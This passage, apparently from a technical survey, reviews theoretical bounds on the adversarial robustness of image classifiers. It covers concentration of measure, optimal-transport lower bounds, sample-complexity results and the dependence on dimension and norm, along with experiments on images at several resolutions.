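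A simpler classifier cuts this to 10% by assigning a point to class 2 exactly when its second coordinate is within w/2 + r of zero. It fails only on points of class 1 near the crossing. But two classes that each fill half of the cube, with a flat boundary between them, also have an adversarial risk of 10% at this budget, so thinness in a single direction makes little difference here.

Classifiers can be much more robust when the classes are lower-dimensional. Suppose that class 1 consists of unit vectors in a 20-dimensional subspace of a 3,072-dimensional space, and class 2 consists of unit vectors in a perpendicular 20-dimensional subspace. Any two points from different classes are √2 apart. A classifier that compares the lengths of an input's projections onto the two subspaces withstands every perturbation shorter than half that distance, about 0.707, regardless of how many other dimensions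 there are.

Pal and colleagues also construct a classifier for data near several subspaces that doesn't need to be given the subspaces. It approximates an input as a combination of a few training points and takes a vote among their labels. To find the combination, it multiplies the input by a constant λ and finds the point nearest the result in a certain polytope. Each face of the polytope corresponds to particular training points, so all inputs whose nearest points lie on the same face receive the same label.

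For example, suppose the training points are (1, 0) with label 1 and (0, 1) with label 2. The polytope is then the square with both coordinates between −1 and 1. With λ = 2, the input (1.5, 0.25) becomes (3, 0.5), and the nearest point of the square is (1, 0.5), on the face for label 1. Increasing the input's second coordinate by 0.25 brings it to the edge of the guaranteed region, but the adversary can add any positive amount to its first coordinate without changing the label. A guarantee stated as a maximum L2 distance would not cover these arbitrarily large changes.

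*Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) extends both parts of the theory to L0 perturbations. Localisation is again necessary, and a stronger version that also separates the classes is sufficient.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated that, for 32 by 32 pixel photographs of seeds, a typical class fits in a box that fills about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷ of the cube. But a box around all the classes was also extremely small.

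### Classes more than twice the budget apart

If every two classes are more than 2r apart, a robust classifier is easy to describe: it assigns each input to the nearest class. A perturbation of length r leaves a point of class k within r of that class and more than r from all the others. For two classes A and B, this classifier follows the sign of

f(x) = (d(x, B) − d(x, A))/(2r).

This function changes by at most 1/r times the distance moved. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves the corresponding result for any number of classes, using a locally smooth function whose largest value determines the label.

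Such a distribution is not concentrated at distances up to 2r. If the two classes are equally common, A has probability one half and its 2r-expansion contains none of B, so the concentration function α(2r) is at least one half. Each class can still be concentrated on its own, in which case an imperfect classifier can be vulnerable even though a perfect one is robust, as on the concentric spheres.

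Głuch and Urbanke extend the argument to two classes that are not fully separated. The lowest adversarial risk that any classifier can achieve at budget r equals the smallest probability mass one must remove to leave the classes at least 2r apart. After this removal, the nearest-class rule classifies the remaining points robustly.

### A robust rule that no learner can find

Constructing the nearest-class classifier requires knowing every point that each class can produce, but a learner has only a finite sample. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) gives a family of problems with well-separated classes where accurate classification is easy, but robust classification requires a number of examples that grows exponentially with the dimension.

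In this construction, the first n − 1 coordinates are independent and equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability. An arbitrary function φ of these coordinates determines the label, which is also 1 or −1. The last coordinate is the label multiplied by a small number s.

Points with different labels differ in at least one of the first n − 1 coordinates, so they are more than 2 apart. A classifier with access to φ can round each of those coordinates to 1 or −1, whichever is nearer, and look up the label. This classifier withstands any perturbation shorter than 1. A learner without access to φ can still classify every unperturbed point correctly from the sign of the last coordinate.

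But an adversary with a budget of s can set the last coordinate to zero. The learner then has to rely on φ, and if φ is a random function, the training examples contain no information about its value at combinations they do not include. With m examples in n = ⌈log₂ m⌉ + 7 dimensions (27 for a million examples), the sample covers at most 1/64 of the combinations. Any learner is therefore wrong under attack on at least 49% of inputs, on average over the possible functions φ.

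Prach and Lampert also prove that exponentially many examples are enough. Suppose that the inputs lie in the unit cube and some classifier withstands all L-infinity perturbations of up to r. Then the nearest-neighbour classifier has an average accuracy of at least 99% against perturbations of up to r/2 if

m ≥ 37·⌈1/r⌉ⁿ.

The factor 37 comes from dividing the cube into ⌈1/r⌉ⁿ cells with sides of at most r. Any two points in the same cell are within r of each other, and points of different classes are at least 2r apart, so one training example protects every test point in its cell. On average, the cells without a training example have a total probability of at most ⌈1/r⌉ⁿ/(em), which is below 1% for this m. For r = 0.1 and n = 3,072, the condition requires about 4 × 10³⁰⁷³ examples.

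The two theorems show that wide separation and an easy accurate classifier together are not enough to make robust learning feasible. They do not show that real tasks are this hard, because the functions φ have no structure that a learner could use, unlike the rule that separates the concentric spheres by length.

### The least error of any classifier

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, calculate the lowest possible error rate under attack for two equally common classes. They count an attack as successful if the classifier's output differs from the original point's label, as in the corrupted-instance definition.

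Take one point from each class. If they are at most 2r apart, the adversary can move both to the midpoint. The classifier must give the midpoint a single label, so it gets at least one of the two points wrong. The best bound comes from pairing off as much of one class as possible with points of the other class that are at most 2r away. This is an optimal-transport problem in which a pair costs 0 if its points are at most 2r apart and 1 otherwise. If C is the lowest average cost of any pairing, the lowest possible error rate is

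½·(1 − C).

The pairing argument shows that no classifier can do better. For finitely many points, a theorem of König and Egerváry shows that some classifier does this well. By the theorem, the largest number of conflicting pairs that share no points equals the smallest number of points whose removal eliminates all conflicts. Removing those points leaves the separated classes of Głuch and Urbanke. Bhagoji and colleagues prove the result for general distributions, using Kantorovich duality in place of the König–Egerváry theorem.

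If one class always produces the point 0 and the other always produces 1, the lowest possible error under attack is zero when the adversary's budget r is below ½. It is 50% when r is at least ½, because the adversary can then move both points to the middle. Under the error-region definition, a classifier that labels the whole line correctly has zero adversarial risk at every budget.

Suppose inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, with the true label "low" below ½ and "high" above it, and an adversary can move each input by up to r, where r is at most ¼. We can pair each low point within 2r of the boundary with the high point exactly 2r above it. These pairs cover a share 4r of each class, so the least possible error under attack is 2r. The classifier with a threshold at ½ achieves this error.

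For a classifier with error rate p, the error region that expands least is an interval at one end, and its expansion has probability p + r.

| Budget | Least error of any classifier, original label | Least adversarial risk at 1% error, error region | Adversarial risk with no errors, error region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10% | 6% | 0 |
| 0.10 | 20% | 11% | 0 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 26% | 0 |

The transport bound is higher here because it counts moves across the true boundary.

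A gap between the classes reverses the order. If the low inputs are uniform between 0 and 0.4 and the high ones between 0.6 and 1, the lowest error any classifier can achieve at r = 0.05 is zero. But a classifier that errs on 1% of inputs has an adversarial risk of at least 7.25% at the same r, because its error region can expand within one of the classes.

Bhagoji and colleagues point out that their bound can be informative even if some classifier makes no ordinary errors, and that it applies at every perturbation budget, whereas concentration bounds become useful only above some threshold. They solve the transport problem exactly for two Gaussian classes. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) gives related formulas and, for distance-based attacks, explicit bounds that use the high-dimensional geometry of each class.

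The transport bound requires the class distributions, which are rarely known, so Bhagoji and colleagues also apply it to samples. They calculate the distance between every pair of images from different classes, mark the pairs at most 2r apart, and find the largest matching. The result is exact for the sample but can be far too low for the distribution.

For example, suppose two classes each fill half of a sphere in 3,072 dimensions. Pairing every point with its mirror image across the equator shows that the lowest possible error at r = 0.05 is about 49.7%. But in a sample of 2,000 points per class, the closest two points from different classes are typically about 1.35 apart, so the matching contains no conflicts until r reaches about 0.67.

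### Possible escapes from the cube bounds

Shafahi and colleagues discuss four ways to escape their theorems besides exponentially dense classes. One is for the data to lie on a low-dimensional surface, where the density bound U_c is infinite. They reply that adding a little uniform noise to every pixel gives the class a positive volume, and one can then look for adversarial examples near the noisy images.

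The noise makes U_c finite, but U_c can still be enormous. Suppose a class varies in only 20 of 3,072 coordinates and the noise spreads each of the others over an interval of width 0.1. Then U_c is at least 10³⁰⁵², and the theorem gives no guarantee for L2 budgets below about 47, while the cube's longest diagonal is 55.4. Any guarantee would also be limited to the noisy images and wouldn't cover the originals.

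A classifier could also answer "don't know" on most of the cube and assign ordinary labels only in small regions around the data. Shafahi and colleagues accept that this could prevent wrong labels, but note that an adversary could still easily push images into the "don't know" region. Their theorem supports this for classes that are not too dense, since one can treat "don't know" as another label. The harm from these refusals depends on the application. A mail filter can pass a doubtful message to a person, but it is useless if an adversary can make it refuse nearly every message.

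Shafahi and colleagues think that reducing the number of input coordinates before classification, for example by compressing the image, could also help if it does not raise U_c substantially or reduce accuracy. They consider the condition on U_c reasonable but the one on accuracy more demanding.

For instance, averaging each two-by-two block of pixels reduces a 32 by 32 colour image to 768 coordinates and at least halves the L2 length of every perturbation. If U_c stayed the same, the adversary would need at least twice the budget to produce a given change in the reduced image. The effect on U_c depends on how the pixels are related. If they are independent and uniform, averaging raises U_c from 1 to about 10³²⁷, because averages cluster around ½. If the four pixels in each block are always identical, U_c is infinite before averaging and may be finite afterwards.

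Finally, adversarial examples may exist but be too hard to find, because the classifier's output is flat around the input or because the adversary does not know how the classifier works. Shafahi and colleagues accept that this could prevent attacks in practice, since their theorems only show that adversarial examples exist. Garg and colleagues designed their digital-signature task to have this kind of protection.

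## How the bounds change with dimension and with the norm

The table below divides each budget by the typical distance between two random inputs to remove the effect of units. Each budget is enough to raise a 1% error rate to 99% adversarial risk for any error region. The last column is for colour images of 224 by 224 pixels.

| Space and distance | Budget | Typical distance | Ratio | n = 3,072 | n = 150,528 |
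|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit sphere, L2 | 4.65/√n | √2 | 3.29/√n | 5.9% | 0.85% |
| Gaussian (σ = 1), L2 | 4.65 | √(2n) | 3.29/√n | 5.9% | 0.85% |
| Unit cube, L2 | 1.86 | √(n/6) | 4.55/√n | 8.2% | 1.2% |
| Unit cube, L1 | 1.86√n | n/3 | 5.57/√n | 10.0% | 1.4% |
| Unit cube, L0 | 3.03√n | n | 3.03/√n | 5.5% | 0.78% |
| Bit strings, Hamming | 2.33√n | n/2 | 4.65/√n | 8.4% | 1.2% |

Every ratio shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, with a constant between about 3 and 6. The spread of random inputs along one direction is about 1/√n of the typical distance between them, as on the sphere.

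The budgets for the cube may be higher than necessary, unlike those for the sphere, Gaussian data and bit strings. If the errors are the 1% of images with the highest average brightness, reaching 99% risk takes a budget of 1.34 in L2 and 1.34√n in L1. The smallest sufficient budgets therefore lie between these values and the ones in the table.

### Three meanings of "scales with dimension"

The absolute budget, the budget as a share of the input's length, and the error rate required for a fixed robustness change differently with dimension. A claim about how robustness scales can refer to any of the three. In the next table, the first four rows assume a 1% error rate and give the budget for 50% risk.

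| Quantity | n = 784 | n = 3,072 | n = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute budget, unit sphere | 0.083 | 0.042 | 0.006 |
| Absolute budget, Gaussian (σ = 1) | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| Absolute budget, bit strings | 33 flips | 64 flips | 451 flips |
| Share of input length, sphere or Gaussian | 8.3% | 4.2% | 0.60% |
| Error rate at which 50% risk takes 10% of the input length, Gaussian | 0.26% | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻³²⁹ |

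The change in the absolute budget with dimension depends only on the units, but the budget as a share of the input's length falls like 1/√n. The error rate in the last row falls much faster. To keep half of all Gaussian inputs at least a fixed share κ of their length away from any error, the error rate must be below exp(−κ²n/2).

These quantities are easy to mix up. In their review of earlier work, Diochnos and colleagues state that errors on the unit sphere lie within an average L2 distance of order √n. No two points on that sphere are more than 2 apart, and the correct order is 1/√n.

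### L-infinity is the exception

For photographs, a common L-infinity budget is 8/255, which lets every pixel change by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps. Suppose a classifier on the unit cube errs exactly when the first pixel is above 0.99. The error rate is 1%. An adversary with a budget of 8/255 can reach the error region only if the first pixel is above about 0.959, so the adversarial risk is about 4.1%. The other pixels don't affect whether the classifier errs, so the adversarial risk is the same for a hundred pixels as for a million.

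Other regions expand even less. If the classifier errs when the first four pixels are all above 0.684, the error rate is again 1%, and the same budget raises the risk to only 1.46%. The cube inequality of Shafahi and colleagues guarantees a risk of at least 1.23%. They note that some sets nearly match their L-infinity bound, and this region is an example.

Adversarial risk can be much higher when the set of errors has a different shape. If the classifier errs on the 1% of images with the highest average brightness and n = 3,072, a budget of 8/255 raises the risk to 99.99%, because the adversary can brighten every pixel by that amount.

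A formula for flat boundaries explains the difference. Let the errors be the points where w·x + b ≤ 0, with w a vector of L2 length 1. The L2 distance from a point outside this region to the boundary is w·x + b. The L-infinity distance is

(w·x + b)/‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of w. This sum is 1 if the boundary depends on one pixel and √n if it depends equally on all of them. An L2 adversary can put the whole budget into whichever pixels matter. An L-infinity adversary gets the benefit of high dimension only if many pixels matter.

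Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, give the general formula for L_p distances and use it to study Gaussian data. They prove that for independent coordinates with σ = 1 and any p above 2, including L-infinity, the region that expands least is a half-space whose boundary depends on a single coordinate. Its expansion has probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ(E)) + r), the same as in L2. The budget for 99% risk is therefore 4.65 for every such p, but typical distances grow more slowly with n as p increases:

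| Distance | Budget for 99% risk | Typical distance | Ratio, n = 3,072 | Ratio, n = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 4.65√n | 1.13√n·√n | 7.4% | 1.1% |
| L2 | 4.65 | 1.41√n | 5.9% | 0.85% |
| L4 | 4.65 | 1.86·n^(1/4) | 34% | 13% |
| L-infinity | 4.65 | 5.2 and 6.5 | 89% | 72% |

For finite p above 2, the ratio shrinks like n^(−1/p). In L-infinity it shrinks only like 1/√(ln n), because the typical distance is the largest of n random differences, which grows very slowly with n.

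For Gaussian data with covariance matrix Σ, whose entries record how the coordinates vary together, Prescott and colleagues prove that

μ(E_r) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ(E)) + r/‖Σ^(1/2)‖_p) for p ≥ 2.

The norm ‖Σ^(1/2)‖_p is the largest factor by which the matrix square root of Σ can stretch a vector's L_p length. This norm is hard to compute in general, and it is often unclear whether any region attains the bound.

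For L-infinity, the earlier argument for unequal variances gives an exact answer. If the input is its mean plus Σ^(1/2)z, with z a standard Gaussian vector, moving z by an L2 distance t changes each coordinate of the input by at most t times its standard deviation. With s the largest of these standard deviations, the result is

μ(E_r) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ(E)) + r/s).

A half-space that depends only on the most variable coordinate attains this bound, no matter how the coordinates are correlated. If the most variable pixel has a standard deviation of 0.25, the bound guarantees only that a budget of 8/255 raises a 1% error rate to at least 1.4%, for any number of pixels.

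### Half-spaces in real image collections

Prescott and colleagues also searched for slowly expanding half-spaces in real data. To expand slowly, a half-space needs a direction w with small ‖w‖₁ along which the images vary a lot. They computed the images' principal components, which are the directions of greatest variance, and raised the components' entries to various powers to shift weight towards a few pixels. They chose the half-space using half of each dataset and measured its expansion on the other half.

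The table compares their results with those of an earlier method by Mahloujifar, Zhang, Mahmoody and Evans, which used regions built from boxes. Each entry gives the region's probability before and after expansion.

| Data | L-infinity budget | Half-spaces | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, n = 784, σ = 1 | 1.0 | 5.2% → 26.4% | 6.2% → 89.8% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.3% → 1.8% | 1.2% → 7.2% |
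| Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 | 5.2% → 8.0% | 6.1% → 17.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5.2% → 6.3% | 5.9% → 18.1% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.01 | 5.2% → 5.6% | 8.8% → 10.2% |

The Gaussian row is a check on the method, because the smallest possible expansion of a 5% region is known to be 25.95% in that case. The minimum for the image collections is unknown, but it can be no larger than the expansion of any region already found. Apart from sampling error, a theorem that uses only the error rate therefore cannot guarantee much more than 6.3% risk on CIFAR-10 for a classifier that errs on 5% of images. Prescott and colleagues acknowledge that a learning algorithm may be unable to produce a classifier with such an error region.

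### Is the sphere worse for L-infinity?

Shafahi and colleagues observe that their L-infinity guarantees are much stronger on the sphere than on the cube. Their sphere theorem contains the factor exp(−(n − 1)r²/2), which falls quickly as the dimension n grows, while the L-infinity factor in their cube theorem, exp(−πr²), does not depend on n.

Coordinates are typically much smaller on the unit sphere than on the unit cube. Their standard deviation is 0.018 on the sphere with n = 3,072 and 0.289 on the cube. A budget of 8/255, or 0.031, can therefore move a coordinate on the sphere by more than its standard deviation.

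Enlarging the sphere to radius √n gives every coordinate a standard deviation of 1. A distance r on the large sphere corresponds to r/√n on the unit sphere, so the factor becomes

exp(−(n − 1)r²/(2n)) ≈ exp(−r²/2),

and the dependence on n disappears. For a direct comparison with the cube at n = 3,072, the sphere needs a radius of 16, which gives its coordinates the same standard deviation as the cube's. The table shows the smallest adversarial risk at a budget of 8/255 for a classifier with a 1% error rate.

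| Space, n = 3,072 | Standard deviation of a coordinate | Smallest risk at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit sphere | 0.018 | 28% |
| Sphere of radius 16 | 0.289 | 1.33% |
| Sphere of radius √n | 1 | 1.09% |
| Unit cube | 0.289 | between 1.23% and 1.46% |

The sphere and the cube give almost the same guarantee once their coordinates have the same spread, so the sphere's apparent advantage came from its scale.

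### Why L0 needs a different proof

The 1/√n law also holds for L0, although the argument through Gaussian space fails there, as it did for sparse attacks on the cube. Applying that argument to L_p distances shows how its guarantee is lost as p falls towards zero.

For p below 2, the L2 route raises a 1% error rate to 99% risk with an L_p budget of 1.86·n^(1/p − 1/2). As p tends to zero, every changed coordinate contributes nearly 1 to the sum of |xᵢ − yᵢ|^p, which becomes the number of changes. The L2 route limits the sum to

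1.86^p · n^(1 − p/2).

For n = 3,072, this limit is 103 at p = 1 and 562 at p = ½, and it tends to 3,072 as p tends to zero. A limit of 3,072 guarantees only that an adversary who changes every pixel can reach an error, which is trivial.

Talagrand's inequality directly bounds the number of changed coordinates, giving 168 for the same n. Each coordinate of the cube can change by at most 1, so 168 changes also keep the sum of |xᵢ − yᵢ|^p at or below 168 for every positive p. Talagrand's inequality therefore gives a better bound than the L2 route when p is below about 0.86, and a worse one above that.

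The figure of 168 may still be too high. If the errors are the 1% of images with the fewest pixels above ½, the problem is the same as for bit strings, and about 129 changes are enough for 99% risk. So the best constant for L0 on the cube is between 2.33 and 3.03.

### What each proof costs on bit strings

Bit strings are useful for comparing proof methods because Harper's theorem gives the exact answer for them. Each entry below is the number of bit flips that the method guarantees is enough, divided by √n.

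| Method | 1% to 50% | 1% to 99% | One in a million to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harper's theorem with the central limit theorem | 1.16 | 2.33 | 3.54 |
| Harper's theorem with Hoeffding's inequality | 1.52 | 3.03 | 4.15 |
| Talagrand's inequality | 2.30 | 3.03 | 4.29 |
| Two expansions, with α(r) from Talagrand's inequality | 2.30 | 4.60 | 6.11 |

The first row holds for large n, and the others hold for every n. Diochnos and colleagues print the Hoeffding figure for 99% risk as 3.04 because they round up. Talagrand's inequality, in the form that Mahloujifar and colleagues quote, gives exactly the same number, √(2·ln 100) = 3.035. The two methods agree here only because the initial error rate and the share left out of reach are both 1%. If the error rate is p and the share left out of reach is γ, the coefficients are

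√(ln(1/p)/2) + √(ln(1/γ)/2) for Hoeffding, and √(ln(1/p) + ln(1/γ)) for Talagrand.

Hoeffding's figure is smaller whenever p and γ differ.

Hoeffding's inequality loses accuracy because it replaces the normal tail Φ(−z) with exp(−z²/2). At z = 2.33, the true tail is 1% but the estimate is 6.7%. The estimate reaches 1% only at z = 3.03, which makes the budget 30% too large. The relative excess in the budget shrinks for rarer errors, since the exponential factor then accounts for most of the tail's decline.

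The general method of Mahloujifar and colleagues, in the last row, gives a larger budget because it applies an inexact estimate twice. For n = 3,072 and 99% risk, its budget is 255 flips, compared with 168 from Hoeffding or Talagrand and 129 from Harper. All four methods give a budget of order √n, so a weaker proof increases the budget but doesn't change how it scales with dimension.

### Larger images with nothing new in them

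The 1/√n law assumes that each new coordinate adds variation. Shafahi and colleagues examined what happens when images grow without gaining information. They replaced each pixel of an MNIST digit with a b-by-b block of identical pixels, so a 28 by 28 image becomes 56 by 56 for b = 2 and 112 by 112 for b = 4.

Their Theorem 5 states that this enlargement only rescales the limits on robustness. If an adversary with L2 budget r can fool every classifier of the original digits on at least a fraction q of images, then an adversary with budget br can do the same to every classifier of the enlarged digits. The converse also holds.

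Each direction of the proof builds a classifier for one size out of a classifier for the other:

- To classify a small image with a large-image classifier, first enlarge the image. A perturbation of length r in the small image becomes one of length br, because each changed pixel turns into b² changed pixels. If the small-image classifier fails, the large-image classifier inside it has failed at budget br.
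- To classify a large image with a small-image classifier, first average each block. A perturbation of length br in the large image becomes one of length at most r, so the combined classifier fails at budget br only if the small-image classifier fails at budget r.

Shafahi and colleagues state the theorem for a random image of one class c. In that form it has no content, because a classifier that labels every image c never fails on that class. The same proof gives a meaningful statement for a random image from the whole dataset.

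The argument also works for other norms. In L1 the budget grows by a factor of b², and in L-infinity it does not change. In every case, the adversary needs the same change per pixel as before.

The Gaussian bound for unequal variances gives the same result. Enlarging the images multiplies both the total variance and the largest variance by b², so their ratio, which is the relevant dimension, stays the same. This does not follow from the density theorem for the cube, because U_c is infinite for images with duplicated pixels.

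Shafahi and colleagues then trained classifiers at all three sizes. With ordinary training, the networks for enlarged digits were far easier to fool than the network for the originals. Theorem 5 rules out a fundamental limit as the cause, since averaging the blocks would have made the larger images at least as safe. Shafahi and colleagues therefore attribute the difference to weak training.

With adversarial training, the curves of attack success against L2 budget followed the theorem's scaling. The curve for 56×56 images was twice as wide as the one for 28×28 images, and the curve for 112×112 images was twice as wide again. Each curve also rose steeply around a critical budget. Based on these results, Shafahi and colleagues suspect that the adversarially trained networks were close to the fundamental limit. The doubling alone does not establish this, because networks that reached only half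 of the possible robustness at every size would also produce it.

CIFAR-10 images and the 56×56 MNIST digits have almost the same number of coordinates, so dimension also cannot explain why the CIFAR-10 networks were so much easier to fool. A more thorough attack cannot explain it either, because the attack on CIFAR-10 used 20 steps and the one on MNIST used 100.

### Photographs at four resolutions

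Real photographs lie between these two cases, since a sharper picture contains new detail but neighbouring pixels are still similar. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank high-resolution images and measured the effect at 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels on each side. They used photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed and 30 kinds of food, and pictures from ten AI image generators, where the task was to identify the generator.

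For each dataset and size, they trained four architectures in four ways: with no defence, with JPEG compression of the input, with a denoising step, and with adversarial training. This gave 192 networks, each trained and tested at one size. Their attack followed the gradient in small steps until the label changed. They recorded the mean squared error (MSE), r²/n, at which the attack had succeeded on 90% of correctly classified images.

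The table shows their results for the most robust network at each size, with the MSE converted into a typical change per pixel, in brightness steps out of 255. The last two rows give the predictions for the two extreme cases as the number of coordinates grows 39-fold, from 12,288 to 480,000.

| Images | Change per pixel, 64 pixels | Change per pixel, 400 pixels | MSE falls by a factor of | L2 length grows by a factor of |
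|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 6.6 | 1.7 | 15 | 1.6 |
| Food | 4.5 | 1.9 | 5.6 | 2.6 |
| AI-generated | 2.2 | 0.4 | 23 | 1.3 |
| Prediction, evenly spread over the cube | – | – | 39 | 1 |
| Prediction, duplicated pixels | – | – | 1 | 6.25 |

All three datasets fall between the extremes. Larger images needed a smaller change per pixel but a longer perturbation in total, so whether they count as less robust depends on the measure. The effect was strongest for the AI-generated images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that dimension may matter more when a classifier relies on weak cues.

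The cube theorem does not explain the trend. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume of each class as exp(−λn) by fitting a box around at least 30,000 altered copies of its images. For the seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96. The theorem gives no guarantee until the MSE reaches about λ/π, which is 0.93 at 96 pixels. Changing an all-black image to all white gives an MSE of 1, while the successful attacks typically had an MSE between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴. The volume estimates are rough because they depend on how the researchers altered the images, but no plausible correction would account for such a large difference.

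Half of the proof of Theorem 5 also applies to these photographs. Averaging each four-by-four block of an image 256 pixels wide produces an image 64 pixels wide, and averaging never increases the MSE of a perturbation. A classifier for 256-pixel images can therefore average first and then apply the best 64-pixel network. If we ignore small differences in how the images are shrunk, this classifier would withstand between about 4 and 11 times the MSE that the best 256-pixel networks withstood.

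The combined classifier would have the accuracy of the 64-pixel network, which was usually lower. At that accuracy, geometry does not force larger images to be more fragile, and the drop in robustness comes from the features the networks learned to use. Higher accuracy might depend on fine detail that an adversary can alter with a small perturbation, and the experiments do not determine how much of the drop this would explain.

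One of the four architectures resizes every image to 224 by 224 pixels before classifying it, so the input to its network never grows. Without a defence, the MSE needed to fool it on the food photographs still fell by a factor of 6.5 between 64 and 400 pixels, so the size of the network's own input cannot be the cause.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also studied targeted attacks, in which the adversary must produce a particular label. They proved that if each label covers at least a share V of the cube, targeting a chosen label adds at most about √(ln(1/V)/π) to the L2 budget in the cube theorem. For V = 10%, this addition is 0.86 in any dimension, so it becomes negligible relative to typical distances as n grows. The targeted theorem has the same density condition as the untargeted one and is just as uninformative for these photographs.

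In the experiments, targeted attacks on 64-pixel images needed 3.5 to 3.8 times the MSE of untargeted ones, averaged over the target labels. At 400 pixels, the ratio fell to 2.3 for seeds and 2.6 for food, but rose slightly to 3.9 for the AI-generated pictures.
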